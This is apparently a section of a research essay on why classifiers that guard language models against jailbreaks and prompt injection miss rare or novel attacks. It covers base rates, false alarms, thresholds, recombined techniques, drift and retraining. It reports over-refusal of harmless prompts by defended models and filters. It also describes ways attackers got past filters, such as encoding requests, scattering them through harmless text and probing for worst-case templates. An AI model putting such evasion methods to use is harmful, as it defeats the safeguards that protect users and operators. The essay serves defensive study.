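To test the premise directly, a researcher could keep 100, 10, 1 or no copies of a template in the training data, changing nothing else, then retrain the filter each time and measure its miss rate on new prompts that use the template. None of these studies does this. Akhi's experiment is the closest, but it varies the number of examples of a whole type of attack.

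Filters often miss attacks whose format or source is absent from their training data. Rare attacks are probably more likely than common ones to be absent, because developers have had fewer chances to collect them. But there is little evidence so far that filters also do badly on rare attacks that closely resemble their training data.

### Base rates

Lowering a filter's threshold could catch more of the rare attacks, but it would also raise more false alarms. The number of false alarms per attack caught depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and the filter catches 99 percent of attacks and blocks 0.1 percent of harmless prompts. A million prompts would then give the following counts.

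| | Total | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless prompts | 999,900 | about 1,000 |

Only 99 of about 1,099 blocked prompts are attacks, so the filter's precision is 9 percent. For half of the blocked prompts to be attacks, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent while the filter still caught the same 99 attacks. If lowering the threshold caught the one remaining attack but doubled the false alarm rate, the filter would also block about 1,000 more harmless prompts.

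Unusual text is weak evidence of an attack because attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million prompts are attacks, and that 2 percent of attacks use some odd format, compared with 0.01 percent of harmless prompts. The format is 200 times as common among attacks, but a million prompts would include two attacks and about 100 harmless prompts in that format. If a filter blocked the format, about 98 percent of the prompts it blocked would be harmless.

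Test sets hide this problem because attacks often make up about half of their prompts. Shire and Kim's best filter had an F1 score of 0.988 out of 1 on ordinary test prompts. F1 combines precision with the share of attacks caught. They calculated that the filter's precision would be 89.3 percent if one prompt in ten were an attack and 7 percent if one in a thousand were.

### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

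False alarms affect some users more than others. Shire and Kim's best filter blocked 1.2 percent of the harmless prompts in its ordinary test. It blocked 31.4 percent of another 872 harmless prompts, which they collected from public datasets and which touched on subjects such as security, system prompts and model behaviour. A simpler filter based on word frequencies gave a high attack score to a request for help writing instructions that resist hijacking. The 872 prompts were a stress test, so the 31.4 percent rate does not predict the false alarm rate in ordinary use.

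Words typical of attacks can be even more common in harmless text that resembles an attack. *AgentDrift* searched records of agent runs for 26 suspicious terms, such as "security notice" and "transfer". At least one appeared in 71 percent of the attacked runs and in 97.3 percent of the harmless runs that resembled attacks. A filter that relied on these terms would flag a larger share of those harmless runs than of the attacked ones.

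Even text with no instructions in it can set off a filter. Liu ran simulated agents' tools without any attacks and passed the output to the fifteen filters. Their false alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90 percent. One filter from ProtectAI flagged 0.5 percent of ordinary web pages but 30.1 percent of the harmless tool output in AgentDojo and 66.9 percent in τ-bench. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a short message confirming that a password had changed.

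Training a language model itself to resist attacks can produce similar mistakes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave such models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. One model refused the first question 6 percent of the time and the second 90 percent of the time. Before this training, it had refused the second only 4 percent of the time. Attacks in the training data often came late in the prompt, so the model had probably learned to refuse whatever came second. Inserting a single word typical of attacks also raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50 percent, while other technical words had no such effect.

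Training a filter on more harmless prompts that look like attacks may reduce false alarms only on prompts that closely resemble the new examples, so a developer can face the same difficulty with unusual harmless prompts as with rare attacks. When Shire and Kim added 419 such examples, false alarms fell from 48.1 percent to 0.1 percent on similar prompts that they had written for the test. On prompts from public datasets, false alarms barely changed, from 31.4 to 31.0 percent, and adding fewer examples gave much the same result. Adding harmless prompts from the same public sources might have helped more, but Shire and Kim did not test this.

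### Limits of moving the threshold

Adjusting the threshold works best when the filter gives intermediate scores to the prompts it misclassifies. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found that filters can score missed attacks as almost certainly harmless. Biswas set the threshold of each of three released filters to block 1 percent of the harmless prompts in one dataset. With these thresholds fixed, miss rates on different sets of attacks ranged from 1 to 97 percent. In every set with enough misses to measure, the missed attacks had an average score of at most about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

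An operator would have to set the threshold close to zero to catch such attacks, and many harmless prompts also score in that range. Shire and Kim tried this with the ProtectAI filter, one of the three that Biswas tested. Lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.002 raised the share of attacks it caught from 85.8 to 91.3 percent, but it also raised the false alarm rate on the full set of difficult harmless prompts from 21.6 to 32.2 percent.

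Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms can be just as ineffective. In one training run, Shire and Kim's best filter scored 32.1 percent of the difficult harmless prompts at 0.9 or higher, so a moderately higher threshold would still have blocked them. They tried thresholds across the whole range for all three of their trained filters, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or above while blocking no more than 10 percent of the difficult prompts from public datasets. The best filter's lowest false alarm rate at that level of F1 was 22.6 percent.

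Sometimes the text alone is not enough to classify it. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that uses a grammar tool. The tool might return the advice "use active voice for clarity", which is an instruction but also what the user needs. A filter that treats every instruction in tool output as an attack will block it. Jia and colleagues instead trained a classifier to distinguish instructions that conflict with the user's task, instructions that fit it, and text with no relevant instructions. It does this by measuring how strongly the model connects the new text to the original task.

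Knowing the user's task is not always enough to detect an attack. Liu gave two general-purpose language models the user's request and the tool output, and asked whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, the models caught between 54 and 78 percent of the attacks in the two agent benchmarks. The best dedicated filter caught more in both benchmarks without seeing the request.

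## Whether new attacks are old techniques recombined

The third premise is that rare attacks are not just old techniques in new combinations. An optimist about filters can deny this. If attackers draw on a few dozen techniques, a developer can collect examples of each, and a filter that learns them may catch prompts that nobody has sent before.

This reply assumes that attackers build nearly all of their new attacks from known techniques, and that filters recognise those techniques in combinations that were not in their training data. The first assumption could easily hold without the second.

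### New wording, new combinations and new techniques

The email assistant's filter might be trained on messages that claim authority and messages that put their request in code, but none that do both. If an attacker writes a new message posing as an administrator, only the wording is new. To catch it, the filter must give similar scores to texts that do the same thing in different words.

If the attacker also puts the request in code, the combination is new, and the filter must recognise at least one of the techniques when both are present. If the attacker instead imitates output from the assistant's own system, and no training example did so, the technique itself is new. The filter can then catch the message only if the technique resembles one it has learned or if something else, such as the request, reveals the attack.

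New wordings are practically unlimited. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows about 10²⁵⁰ texts of 50 pieces. Combinations are far fewer but can still look endless. Their taxonomy has 34 techniques, and the median template from their benchmarks uses three. The number of ways to choose three techniques from 34 is

34 × 33 × 32 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 5,984.

If each combination is counted as a separate attack, new attacks could keep appearing long after all 34 techniques had been seen. A single new technique would add 561 combinations of three, one for each pair of old techniques. A steady supply of new combinations therefore doesn't show whether attackers are inventing new techniques.

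The answer also depends on how broadly the list defines each technique. If one entry covers all encodings, an attacker who invents a cipher is using an old technique, but a filter that wasn't trained on that cipher may be unable to decode it.

### Evidence that attackers recombine

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) tests whether new attacks recombine old techniques, using jailbreaks from 32 papers published over two years. The researchers used language models to extract the "skills" in each attack, condensed these into a dictionary, and checked whether a few skills from earlier attacks were enough to describe later ones. They largely were, and the descriptions improved as the dictionary covered more skills. Models trained on varied combinations of the skills also resisted unseen jailbreaks better.

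The attacks in these 32 papers may overlap more than those of strangers typing into a chatbot, because researchers read one another's work and often publish improvements on an earlier attack. A dictionary may also describe new attacks well only because its entries are general. An entry such as "adds a fictional setting" would fit many attacks, including some that a filter trained on the earlier examples would miss.

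Damianakis and Psounis take a similar view of prompt injections. Attackers can now plant instructions in the descriptions of software tools, in an assistant's long-term memory, and in messages between agents, but Damianakis and Psounis classify all of these as new channels for familiar techniques. An old technique can still get past a filter when it arrives through a new channel, as Liu found when PIGuard missed many familiar attacks inside tool output.

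### Filters trained on generated examples

A developer can generate combinations of techniques before any attacker uses them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this. The developers wrote a list of forbidden topics, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and a list of permitted ones, such as school chemistry. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers covering both lists.

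The developers varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, and applying jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. They also gave a model descriptions of known techniques and had it write more attacks. They varied harmless examples as well as harmful ones, which made the filter less likely to treat text as an attack just because it was encoded, as Akhi's filter apparently did.

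Anthropic tested three versions of these filters in different ways.

| | Prototype (2025) | Revised version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | People, over 3,000 hours | 5,681 automated attempts | People, about 1,736 hours |
| What got through | 9 of 113 reports answered more than six of ten questions | Under 5% of attempts | One jailbreak answered more than five of eight questions |
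| Effect on real traffic | Refused about 44% | Raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points | Refused 0.05% |
| Computing cost | Not comparable | 23.7% on top of the model's own | About a fortieth of an earlier single classifier's |

In the tests with people, an estimated 183 participants attacked the prototype, looking for one jailbreak that would work on all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Nobody found such a jailbreak. But the prototype refused 44 percent of traffic, which is far too strict for ordinary use, and a filter that strict will stop many attacks without recognising how they work.

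The revised version tests novelty better because Sharma and colleagues built the 5,681 attempts from techniques and transformations they had not used to vary the training examples. The system blocked over 95 percent of them, compared with 14 percent for the same model without the filters.

This is strong evidence that a filter can catch unfamiliar attacks, but it has three weaknesses. A technique missing from the variations could still have appeared in the attacks that a model wrote from descriptions. The developers also chose the filters' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, which may have inflated the result. And they report only one figure for the whole set, which doesn't distinguish new techniques from new combinations of old ones.

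The 2026 successor, which Cunningham and colleagues built from a probe and a separate classifier, faced about 198,000 attempts and had one serious breach, which took 30 hours to find. At the rate measured for the older pair of classifiers, that many attempts would have produced about four breaches on average. Even at that rate, one breach or none would occur about 12 percent of the time if attempts were independent, so the lower breach rate could be partly luck. The reduction in computation is much clearer than the reduction in breaches.

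Human testing of a filter also shows only the attacks that those testers could find. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions from an intermediate version. Outside experts then found jailbreaks that worked across most questions, using substantial effort and automated tools. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company has since built an automated attacker that meets its goal of matching or exceeding its bounty participants. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that the automated attacker did better in 23 of 24 tests, within 48 hours.

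### Recognising the parts but missing the whole

Combining techniques could make an attack easier to catch. Suppose a filter misses each of three techniques 10 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent. If recognising any one technique is enough to block the prompt, an attack that uses all three gets through only 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Misses are not independent when one technique hides another. If the attacker encodes the whole message, a filter that cannot decode it cannot detect the false claim of authority or the role-play. The miss rate for the combination is then the miss rate for encoded text, however well the filter recognises the other two techniques.

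In other attacks, each part is harmless by itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got past the older pair of classifiers by scattering pieces of a forbidden request through a longer, harmless text and having the model reassemble them. Others had the model replace sensitive terms in its answer with innocuous ones. A filter that checked only the separate pieces, or only the disguised answer, would detect little that was harmful.

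These attacks reused old techniques, as the optimist predicts, but the optimist expected too much of the filters. Participants in the 2025 test had already tried both encoding harmful tasks and breaking them into innocent-looking parts. Sharma and colleagues had even trained their input filter to block attempts to set up coded communication. Attackers still found versions of these techniques that the filters missed.

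An experiment with probes also casts doubt on how well filters can generalise. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They report 10,800 attempts, although 35 × 300 is 10,500. They tested these on five small open models and trained probes on each model's activations to predict whether an attack would succeed. When the training data included every method, the best probes were at least 70 percent accurate on all five models and over 80 percent accurate on three.

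The researchers then withheld each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Average accuracy ranged from 41 to 79 percent, depending on the model and the type of probe, while guessing would give 50 percent. All the averages above 64 percent came from one model, which had no safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different kinds of jailbreak exploit different features of the prompt. They argue against the idea that jailbreaks share a universal internal feature, which they attribute to several other researchers, including Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026; preprint 2024).

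The probes' results are weaker evidence against filters than they may appear. Every prompt in the dataset was an attack, and the probes had to predict which attacks would work. A filter has to tell attacks from harmless prompts, so it could flag all 10,800 correctly without predicting which would succeed. Some of the 35 methods are single templates, so the training data may still contain the technique of a withheld method. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features that their probes could not detect.

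The classifiers mentioned earlier performed well on some unseen types of attack, especially those closely related to their training data, but badly on others. Training a filter on some techniques can evidently help it detect others, but nobody can safely assume that it will help with a particular one.

One response is to train defences without any list of techniques. Some defences adjust a model's activations while it runs so that it refuses jailbreaks, but existing versions learn from a fixed set of attacks and can fail on others. *Steering Beyond the Support* proposes simulating the activations of a successfully attacked model without using any known attack strategy. This method does not depend on new attacks being recombinations of old techniques, but it works only if the simulated activations resemble those that future attacks will produce.

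### Filtering by form or by content

A filter can look for the form of an attack, such as a claim of authority or a passage in code, or for content that the developer has forbidden. A jailbreak's form can vary enormously, but the attacker still wants an answer that contains the forbidden information. If the filter can detect that information in the answer, it can ignore most of the variation in prompts.

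Sharma and colleagues' results support this reasoning. Their output filters did better on the attacks built from withheld techniques. They suggest that the answers may have been familiar even though the prompts were not. The withheld techniques also tended to make the guarded model's answers worse, which may have made those answers look more suspicious. In a separate test on a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, adding an output filter to an input filter cut the attack success rate from 2 to 0.5 percent.

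So the 95 percent result is better evidence for filtering by content than for the recombination hypothesis, because a filter can detect a forbidden answer even when the prompt is not made up of familiar techniques.

Content filters on prompts benefit less, because they still have to interpret a disguised request. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard blocked 72 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. It did substantially worse when the same requests were encoded, put into program code, or inserted into a template.

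The guarded model can also judge the conversation after it has answered, since it has already had to interpret the prompt. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with Claude. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, the model flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. These percentages exclude any misuse that the stronger classifier missed. Still, the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods did not.

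Filtering by content only partly avoids the problem of rare cases. The developer has to anticipate which topics to forbid, and Sangfor's deployed filter often failed on topics missing from its training data. An attacker can also make requests closer to the boundary of what the filter forbids. In the 2025 test, the most successful participants mainly reworded harmful questions to seem innocent, or got very long answers that scored well because they covered so much. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

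Attackers can also disguise the answer, as in the attack that replaces sensitive terms, but this may make the answer less accurate.

The content of a prompt injection is much less informative, because an injection only has to override someone else's instructions and the attacker's request can be ordinary. Damianakis and Psounis give the examples of making a support chatbot recommend a competitor and making a translation tool write computer code. Neither output would be harmful if the right person had asked for it.

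The same is true of the email assistant. Sending meeting notes to an outside address is a normal task if the user requests it, but theft if the instruction comes from a stranger's email. A content filter would receive the same notes and the same address either way. To distinguish the two cases, it would need information about who gave the instruction and what the user wanted. Even then, it might perform poorly, as general-purpose models did when Liu gave them the user's request.

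A content filter can still catch injections whose goal is forbidden in every context, such as getting instructions for making a weapon. For other injections, developers may do better to restrict what instructions from untrusted sources can cause. Damianakis and Psounis mention systems that control which actions an agent can take and where its data can go, regardless of how the model responds to the text. Such a system can block the theft of the notes without recognising the technique, but it doesn't prevent the model from treating data as instructions.

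### An experiment that would decide the matter

The effect of recombination depends on how often each kind of novelty occurs and how often the filter misses it. Suppose that among attacks absent from the training data, 80 percent are new only in wording, 18 percent are new combinations of known techniques, and 2 percent contain a new technique. If the filter misses 2, 10 and 60 percent respectively, its overall miss rate is 4.6 percent. If it instead misses 50 percent of the new combinations, the overall rate rises to 11.8 percent, even though the share of attacks with new techniques is unchanged.

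Measuring the miss rates would require a controlled experiment. Researchers could choose a list of techniques and apply them, singly and in combinations of two or three, to the same harmful and harmless requests. They would train one filter only on single techniques and another on single techniques plus half of the combinations. They would also train other filters, each on data that leaves out a different technique entirely. All the filters would train on the same number of examples.

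The researchers would then set each filter's threshold to give the same false alarm rate on harmless prompts that use the same techniques. Otherwise, a filter could appear to recognise a new combination when it was just blocking everything unusual. They would compare miss rates on new wordings, withheld combinations, and attacks that use the removed technique, and report results separately for filters on prompts and filters on answers. Repeating the experiment on injections would show how much the filters depend on forbidden content.

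To measure how often each kind of novelty occurs, researchers would need attacks from real use. They could freeze the list of techniques and the filter on a certain date, then sample later conversations at random, because a sample selected by the filter would leave out the attacks it missed. People who did not know the filter's decisions would label each attack as new in wording, combination or technique. They would have to define what counts as a new technique beforehand; otherwise they could stretch the old descriptions to fit any attack.

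Training a filter on single techniques would be enough against ordinary attackers if few later attacks used a new technique and the filter caught withheld combinations about as often as familiar ones. If the filter needed examples of each combination, covering every set of three from 34 techniques would require examples of 5,984 combinations.

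## Change over time and retraining

A rare prompt can become common once someone shares it, so the tail of the distribution changes over time. Operators can update their filters by training them on attacks that got through. This works well against attacks that many people go on to use, but much less well against an attack that someone uses only once.

### A changing mix and new arrivals

Drift is a change over time in the mix of attacks or harmless prompts that a filter receives. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025), a study of malware detection, uses the term for changes in the inputs, in the share of inputs that are malicious, and in the correct label for the same input. The correct label changes, for example, when a developer forbids a topic that it used to allow.

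A filter's miss rate can rise even when attackers use no new templates. Suppose a filter misses 1 percent of attacks that use template A and 20 percent of those that use template B. If B's share of attacks grows from 5 to 40 percent, the overall miss rate rises from about 2 to 8.6 percent. Suppose instead that A and B keep their original proportions, but a new template accounts for 10 percent of all attacks and the filter misses 60 percent of those. The overall miss rate then rises to about 7.8 percent. The two increases are similar, but the operator already has examples of B to train on and has none of the new template.

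Harmless traffic also changes over time. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that a threshold chosen on one set of harmless prompts may produce a different false alarm rate on another. This could happen when an operator connects a chatbot to new tools, since one of the filters Liu tested raised far more false alarms on tool output than on ordinary web pages.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* measures how quickly a filter goes out of date. Its dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from the forum collection in *Do Anything Now*. Before adding them, the researchers corrected the collection's labels and removed jailbreaks that worked for only one request.

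The other 3,000 jailbreaks are simulated. The researchers used archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreak templates, to estimate daily votes for 76 templates. They drew ten templates for each day. About half of the draws imitated novices, who favored templates with more votes, and the rest imitated experienced users, who favored templates whose votes were rising quickly. The researchers inserted a different harmful request into each drawn template.

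One filter was trained on the first month of data and left unchanged. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, its miss rate rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent in nine months and averaged about 4 percent. Another filter was retrained every week on its own labels, meaning that its decisions about the past week's prompts were treated as correct. It missed only 0.3 percent of jailbreaks, the same as a filter retrained every week on human labels.

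The study cannot show that real attackers concentrate on a few templates, because sampling by votes itself makes some templates common in the data. No more than 76 templates supply over three quarters of the jailbreaks, at about 40 copies each. This repetition also favours retraining, since a template that appears once will probably appear again. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the filter or change their prompts to avoid it.

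The dataset also has too high a proportion of attacks. It has about one jailbreak for every five harmless prompts, but the researchers found only 54 in their WildChat sample, or about one prompt in 365. Their search would have missed jailbreaks that did not produce a toxic answer, so the true proportion in WildChat may be higher.

A filter that labels its own training data also learns from its false alarms, which make up a larger share of its attack labels when attacks are rare. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, about 0.5 percent of the prompts that the filter labelled as attacks in this dataset would be harmless, compared with about 27 percent if one prompt in 365 were an attack. DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that trained on its own labels, had a similar problem. According to Alam and colleagues, its performance collapsed when later researchers corrected biases in the original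 tests, such as an unrealistic ratio of harmless to malicious programs.

### Why self-labelling works when drift is slow

Self-labelling can keep up with slow drift through the following steps.

1. Training leaves a margin between the filter's decision boundary and most of the known attacks.
2. The next week's attacks differ slightly from the old ones, but most are still on the correct side of the boundary.
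3. The filter therefore labels most of them correctly.
4. Retraining on these labels moves the boundary and restores the margin around the new attacks.
5. The following week's attacks can then move a little further without crossing the boundary.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a version of this argument for simple classifiers. Suppose that examples move by at most ρ between rounds and that training aims for a margin of 1/*R*, which is larger than ρ. With high probability,

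new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρ*R*) × old loss + α* + sampling error.

The loss measures mistakes and near-mistakes, and α* is the lowest loss that any classifier of this type could achieve on the new data. The multiplier is at least 2, so the upper limit on the loss at least doubles every round and soon becomes useless. Kumar and colleagues also construct a case in which the loss itself doubles every two rounds. The theorem explains how self-labelling can work but doesn't guarantee that it will work for nine months of weekly retraining.

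If the filter labels a wholly new attack harmless, retraining on that label teaches it that similar prompts are harmless too. Discarding uncertain labels would not necessarily help, because filters can be confident about their mistakes, as Biswas found.

It also does not help if the new attack becomes common slowly. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier on nearly upright handwritten digits and tried to adapt it to digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Self-labelling reached 87.9 percent accuracy when the angles increased gradually. It reached only 33.5 percent when the angles stayed fixed and the share of rotated digits increased gradually, about the same as when they adapted the classifier to the rotated digits directly. By analogy, self-labelling can adapt a filter to a template whose wording changes in small steps, but it may fail on a very different template even if that template becomes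 common over months.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, self-labelling also did much worse when the researchers gave the filter less initial data or retrained it less often. The table gives miss rates at a false alarm rate of 0.3 percent.

| Initial data | Retraining interval | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | One week | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | One week | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
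| One week | One month | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One week | Two months | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

With one week of initial data and retraining every month or two, self-labelling was almost useless. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it was worse than leaving the filter unchanged, although the researchers ran these comparisons only once. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives a likely reason why the interval matters, which is that larger changes between rounds make a classifier's own labels less accurate.

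Human labels worked well in every row, so the main difficulty was labelling the new attacks correctly. An operator who cannot label everything by hand needs another way to find the attacks that the filter mislabels.

### Recognising attacks by their effect

The second method in *JailbreaksOverTime* tests what a prompt does to a language model. It requires no training on labelled jailbreaks and has three stages.

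First, a moderation filter checks whether the model's answer to the prompt was harmful. If the answer was not harmful, the method ignores the prompt. Otherwise, a language model separates the template from the request inside it. The method then inserts ten other harmful requests into the template, each for a different kind of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small language model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the method classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak.

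The variety of requests is important because a long story written to get one kind of forbidden content may keep producing that content whatever request the method inserts. A general-purpose jailbreak should produce a different kind of harm for each request.

At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the second method missed 4.1 percent of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, and 18.5 percent of all jailbreaks. The self-labelling filter missed only 0.2 percent at the same false alarm rate. But the second method was better at catching two kinds of automatically generated attack absent from the dataset. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught 51 percent of one kind and 79 percent of the other, while the self-labelling filter caught 10 and 14 percent.

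This method needs the model's answer and then up to ten more, so it is better suited to finding attacks after the fact than to blocking them. The researchers suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who could add them to the filter's training data. The method will tend to miss jailbreaks that work for only one request. It would also miss many prompt injections, because an injection can succeed without producing a harmful answer.

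### Noticing an unfamiliar attack

Other methods look for traffic that differs from the filter's training data. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares a series of attack prompts with each known attack method separately, to avoid raising an alarm whenever the mix of known attacks changes. The detector raises an alarm only if the best-matching method explains the last ten prompts poorly three times in a row, which takes 12 prompts.

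The detector flagged 46 percent of switches to an unseen attack method, and a version that used the whole history of prompts flagged 65 percent. Both rarely raised an alarm when attackers switched between known methods. Unseen methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because each series contained only attacks and used one method at a time. An attack that appears once among thousands of unrelated prompts would not produce 12 similar prompts in a row.

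A filter that detects unusual wording can miss attacks written in ordinary language. *AdaptiveGuard*, which flags unfamiliar prompts and updates itself on them, detected 95.5 percent of unseen jailbreak prompts in its own evaluation. But when *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* tested AdaptiveGuard on six new threats, it did not react to two of them, both kinds of misinformation that users requested in plain language.

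Monitoring a filter's scores can miss attacks. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that a monitoring system detected an artificially introduced change in 17 of 20 tests, after about 33 steps on average. However, some automated attacks received scores of about 0.01 from the filter they targeted, so its scores alone could not distinguish them from harmless prompts. Other classifiers gave some of these attacks unusual scores, so monitoring a second classifier may help detect them.

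### Turning one example into a thousand

An operator may need only one example of a new attack to retrain a filter against it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six jailbreak strategies. They gave a language model one successful example of each strategy and had it write about 1,000 similar attacks with different harmful requests. They then trained a filter on these attacks and on harmless prompts.

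The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks that used the same strategies. It fell by a factor of more than 15 on variants that the researchers made, for example, by changing the encoding. Most of the improvement came from the generated attacks. Across both kinds of test, the success rate was 12 percent when the filter trained only on copies of the original examples and about 1.3 percent when it trained on the generated ones.

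However, Peng and colleagues assumed that someone could recognise a successful attack afterwards, and they prepared the variants in advance instead of letting attackers respond to the new filter. They also measured false alarms on WildChat, the source of the harmless training prompts, so the small increase they found may understate the increase on other traffic.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a similar system that the company Sangfor has used since April 2026. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples, from which language models generate about 4,000 attacks and harmless prompts. The system then retrains the filter from its original base model on the data kept from every round, so that the filter does not forget earlier threats. This takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand.

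Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff had to take over the remaining one, an attack in a language for which the models generated poor training data. Among requests for help with gambling, the original filter caught 43 percent of the harmful ones and blocked 18 percent of the harmless ones. After retraining, it caught 99 percent and blocked 1.5 percent, respectively. Requiring people to confirm each threat slows the process but makes it harder for attackers to corrupt the training data.

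*GuardrailAgent* instead searches for newly published attacks at regular intervals, such as every week or month. It prioritizes popular datasets, so it may be slow to find little-known attacks.

OpenAI also tries to find attacks before anyone uses them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that writes injections against the company's browser agent, simulates the agent's response and revises the injections. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the successful ones and strengthens other safeguards. It also uses techniques seen in real attacks. The automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. Even so, OpenAI expects prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

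### Harm before the patch

A simple model shows which attacks retraining can stop. Suppose people use an attack *u* times a day, the operator takes *d* days to detect it, and retraining and releasing the filter takes another *r* days. Then

uses before the patch = *u*(*d* + *r*).

The harm done before the patch is the number of uses before the patch times the average harm per use. If people would otherwise have used the attack at the same rate for *L* days, a perfect patch prevents a share 1 − (*d* + *r*)/*L* of the harm. It prevents none if *L* is less than *d* + *r*.

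*Do Anything Now* reports that large communities of similar jailbreaks lasted 208 days on average and small ones 42 days. These figures are based on when people posted the prompts, not when they used them, so they give only a rough idea of *L*.

| Time from first use to patch | Attack lasting 208 days | Attack lasting 42 days | Attack used on one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 98% prevented | 90% prevented | 0% prevented |
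| 30 days | 86% prevented | 29% prevented | 0% prevented |

The time to detect an attack also depends on how often people use it. If each use has a 1 percent chance of coming to the operator's attention, perhaps through a complaint, the operator will find out after 100 uses on average. That takes half a day at 200 uses a day, but almost two years at one use a week. More generally, if the chance per use is *q*, *d* is 1/(*qu*) on average, and the expected number of uses before the patch is about 1/*q* + *ur*.

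If retraining takes one day, attackers use the popular attack about 300 times before the patch. Without the patch, they would have used it 41,600 times over 208 days, so the patch prevents more than 99 percent of those uses. The operator has a 1 percent chance of noticing an attack used only once, and by then the attack is already over.

Sangfor's estimate of 16 to 24 hours covers *r* plus the time needed to confirm a threat, but not the time before anyone notices it. One of the company's detectors, which looks for unfamiliar harmful topics, alerts staff only after it has grouped at least 30 unusual conversations. An attack used five times could not trigger an alert on its own.

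Delay in patching does the most harm while an attack is spreading. If people use an attack once on the first day and use doubles every day, there will be 15 uses in the first four days and 255 in the first eight. Patching after four days instead of eight would therefore reduce the number of uses before the patch by 94 percent. However, an attacker who can quickly find a new version after each patch can start the spread again.

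Retraining is a poor defence against a single attack that does great harm. If one email causes an assistant to send a company's confidential notes to a stranger, a patch the next day will not undo the disclosure. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone when one harmful answer can cause substantial damage. They note that rapid response may work better if attackers first try a jailbreak on less dangerous requests, because the operator then has a chance to detect it before the serious attempt.

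Retraining on one rare attack can help against others that resemble it. Suppose that 1,000 attacks would get past an unchanged filter, of which 800 use shared templates and 200 each use a template that appears only once. If patches stop 95 percent of the first group and none of the second, 240 attacks still get through, and the rare templates' share of successful attacks rises from 20 to 83 percent. If training on the first few rare attacks also let the filter catch half of the 200, only 140 would get through.

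## Attackers who choose their prompt after probing the filter

The fourth premise is that attackers can choose prompts that the filter misses. Counts of past attacks show how often people have used each template, but an attacker who tests the filter first has no reason to use them in the same proportions. How far attackers can depart from the past mix depends on the resources each test takes.

### Average and worst-case miss rates

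As before, *p*ᵢ is the share of past attacks that use template *i*, *m*ᵢ is the filter's miss rate on that template, and the average miss rate is the sum of *p*ᵢ*m*ᵢ. If an attacker instead uses template *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, the miss rate is the sum of *q*ᵢ*m*ᵢ. The attacker chooses *q*ᵢ, so they can raise this sum to the worst-case miss rate, which is the largest *m*ᵢ among the templates they can find or write. The worst-case miss rate does not depend on *p*ᵢ, so a template that nobody has used before counts as much as the most popular one.

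In the earlier example, common templates make up 95 percent of attempts, and the filter catches 99 percent of those but only 40 percent of the rest, or 96 percent overall. Someone who uses only the rest gets past the filter 60 percent of the time. If tries are independent, the chance of getting through at least once in three tries is

1 − 0.40³ = 0.936, or about 94 percent.

The worst case could be higher than 60 percent, because that figure is an average over many rare templates, and some of them may get past the filter every time.

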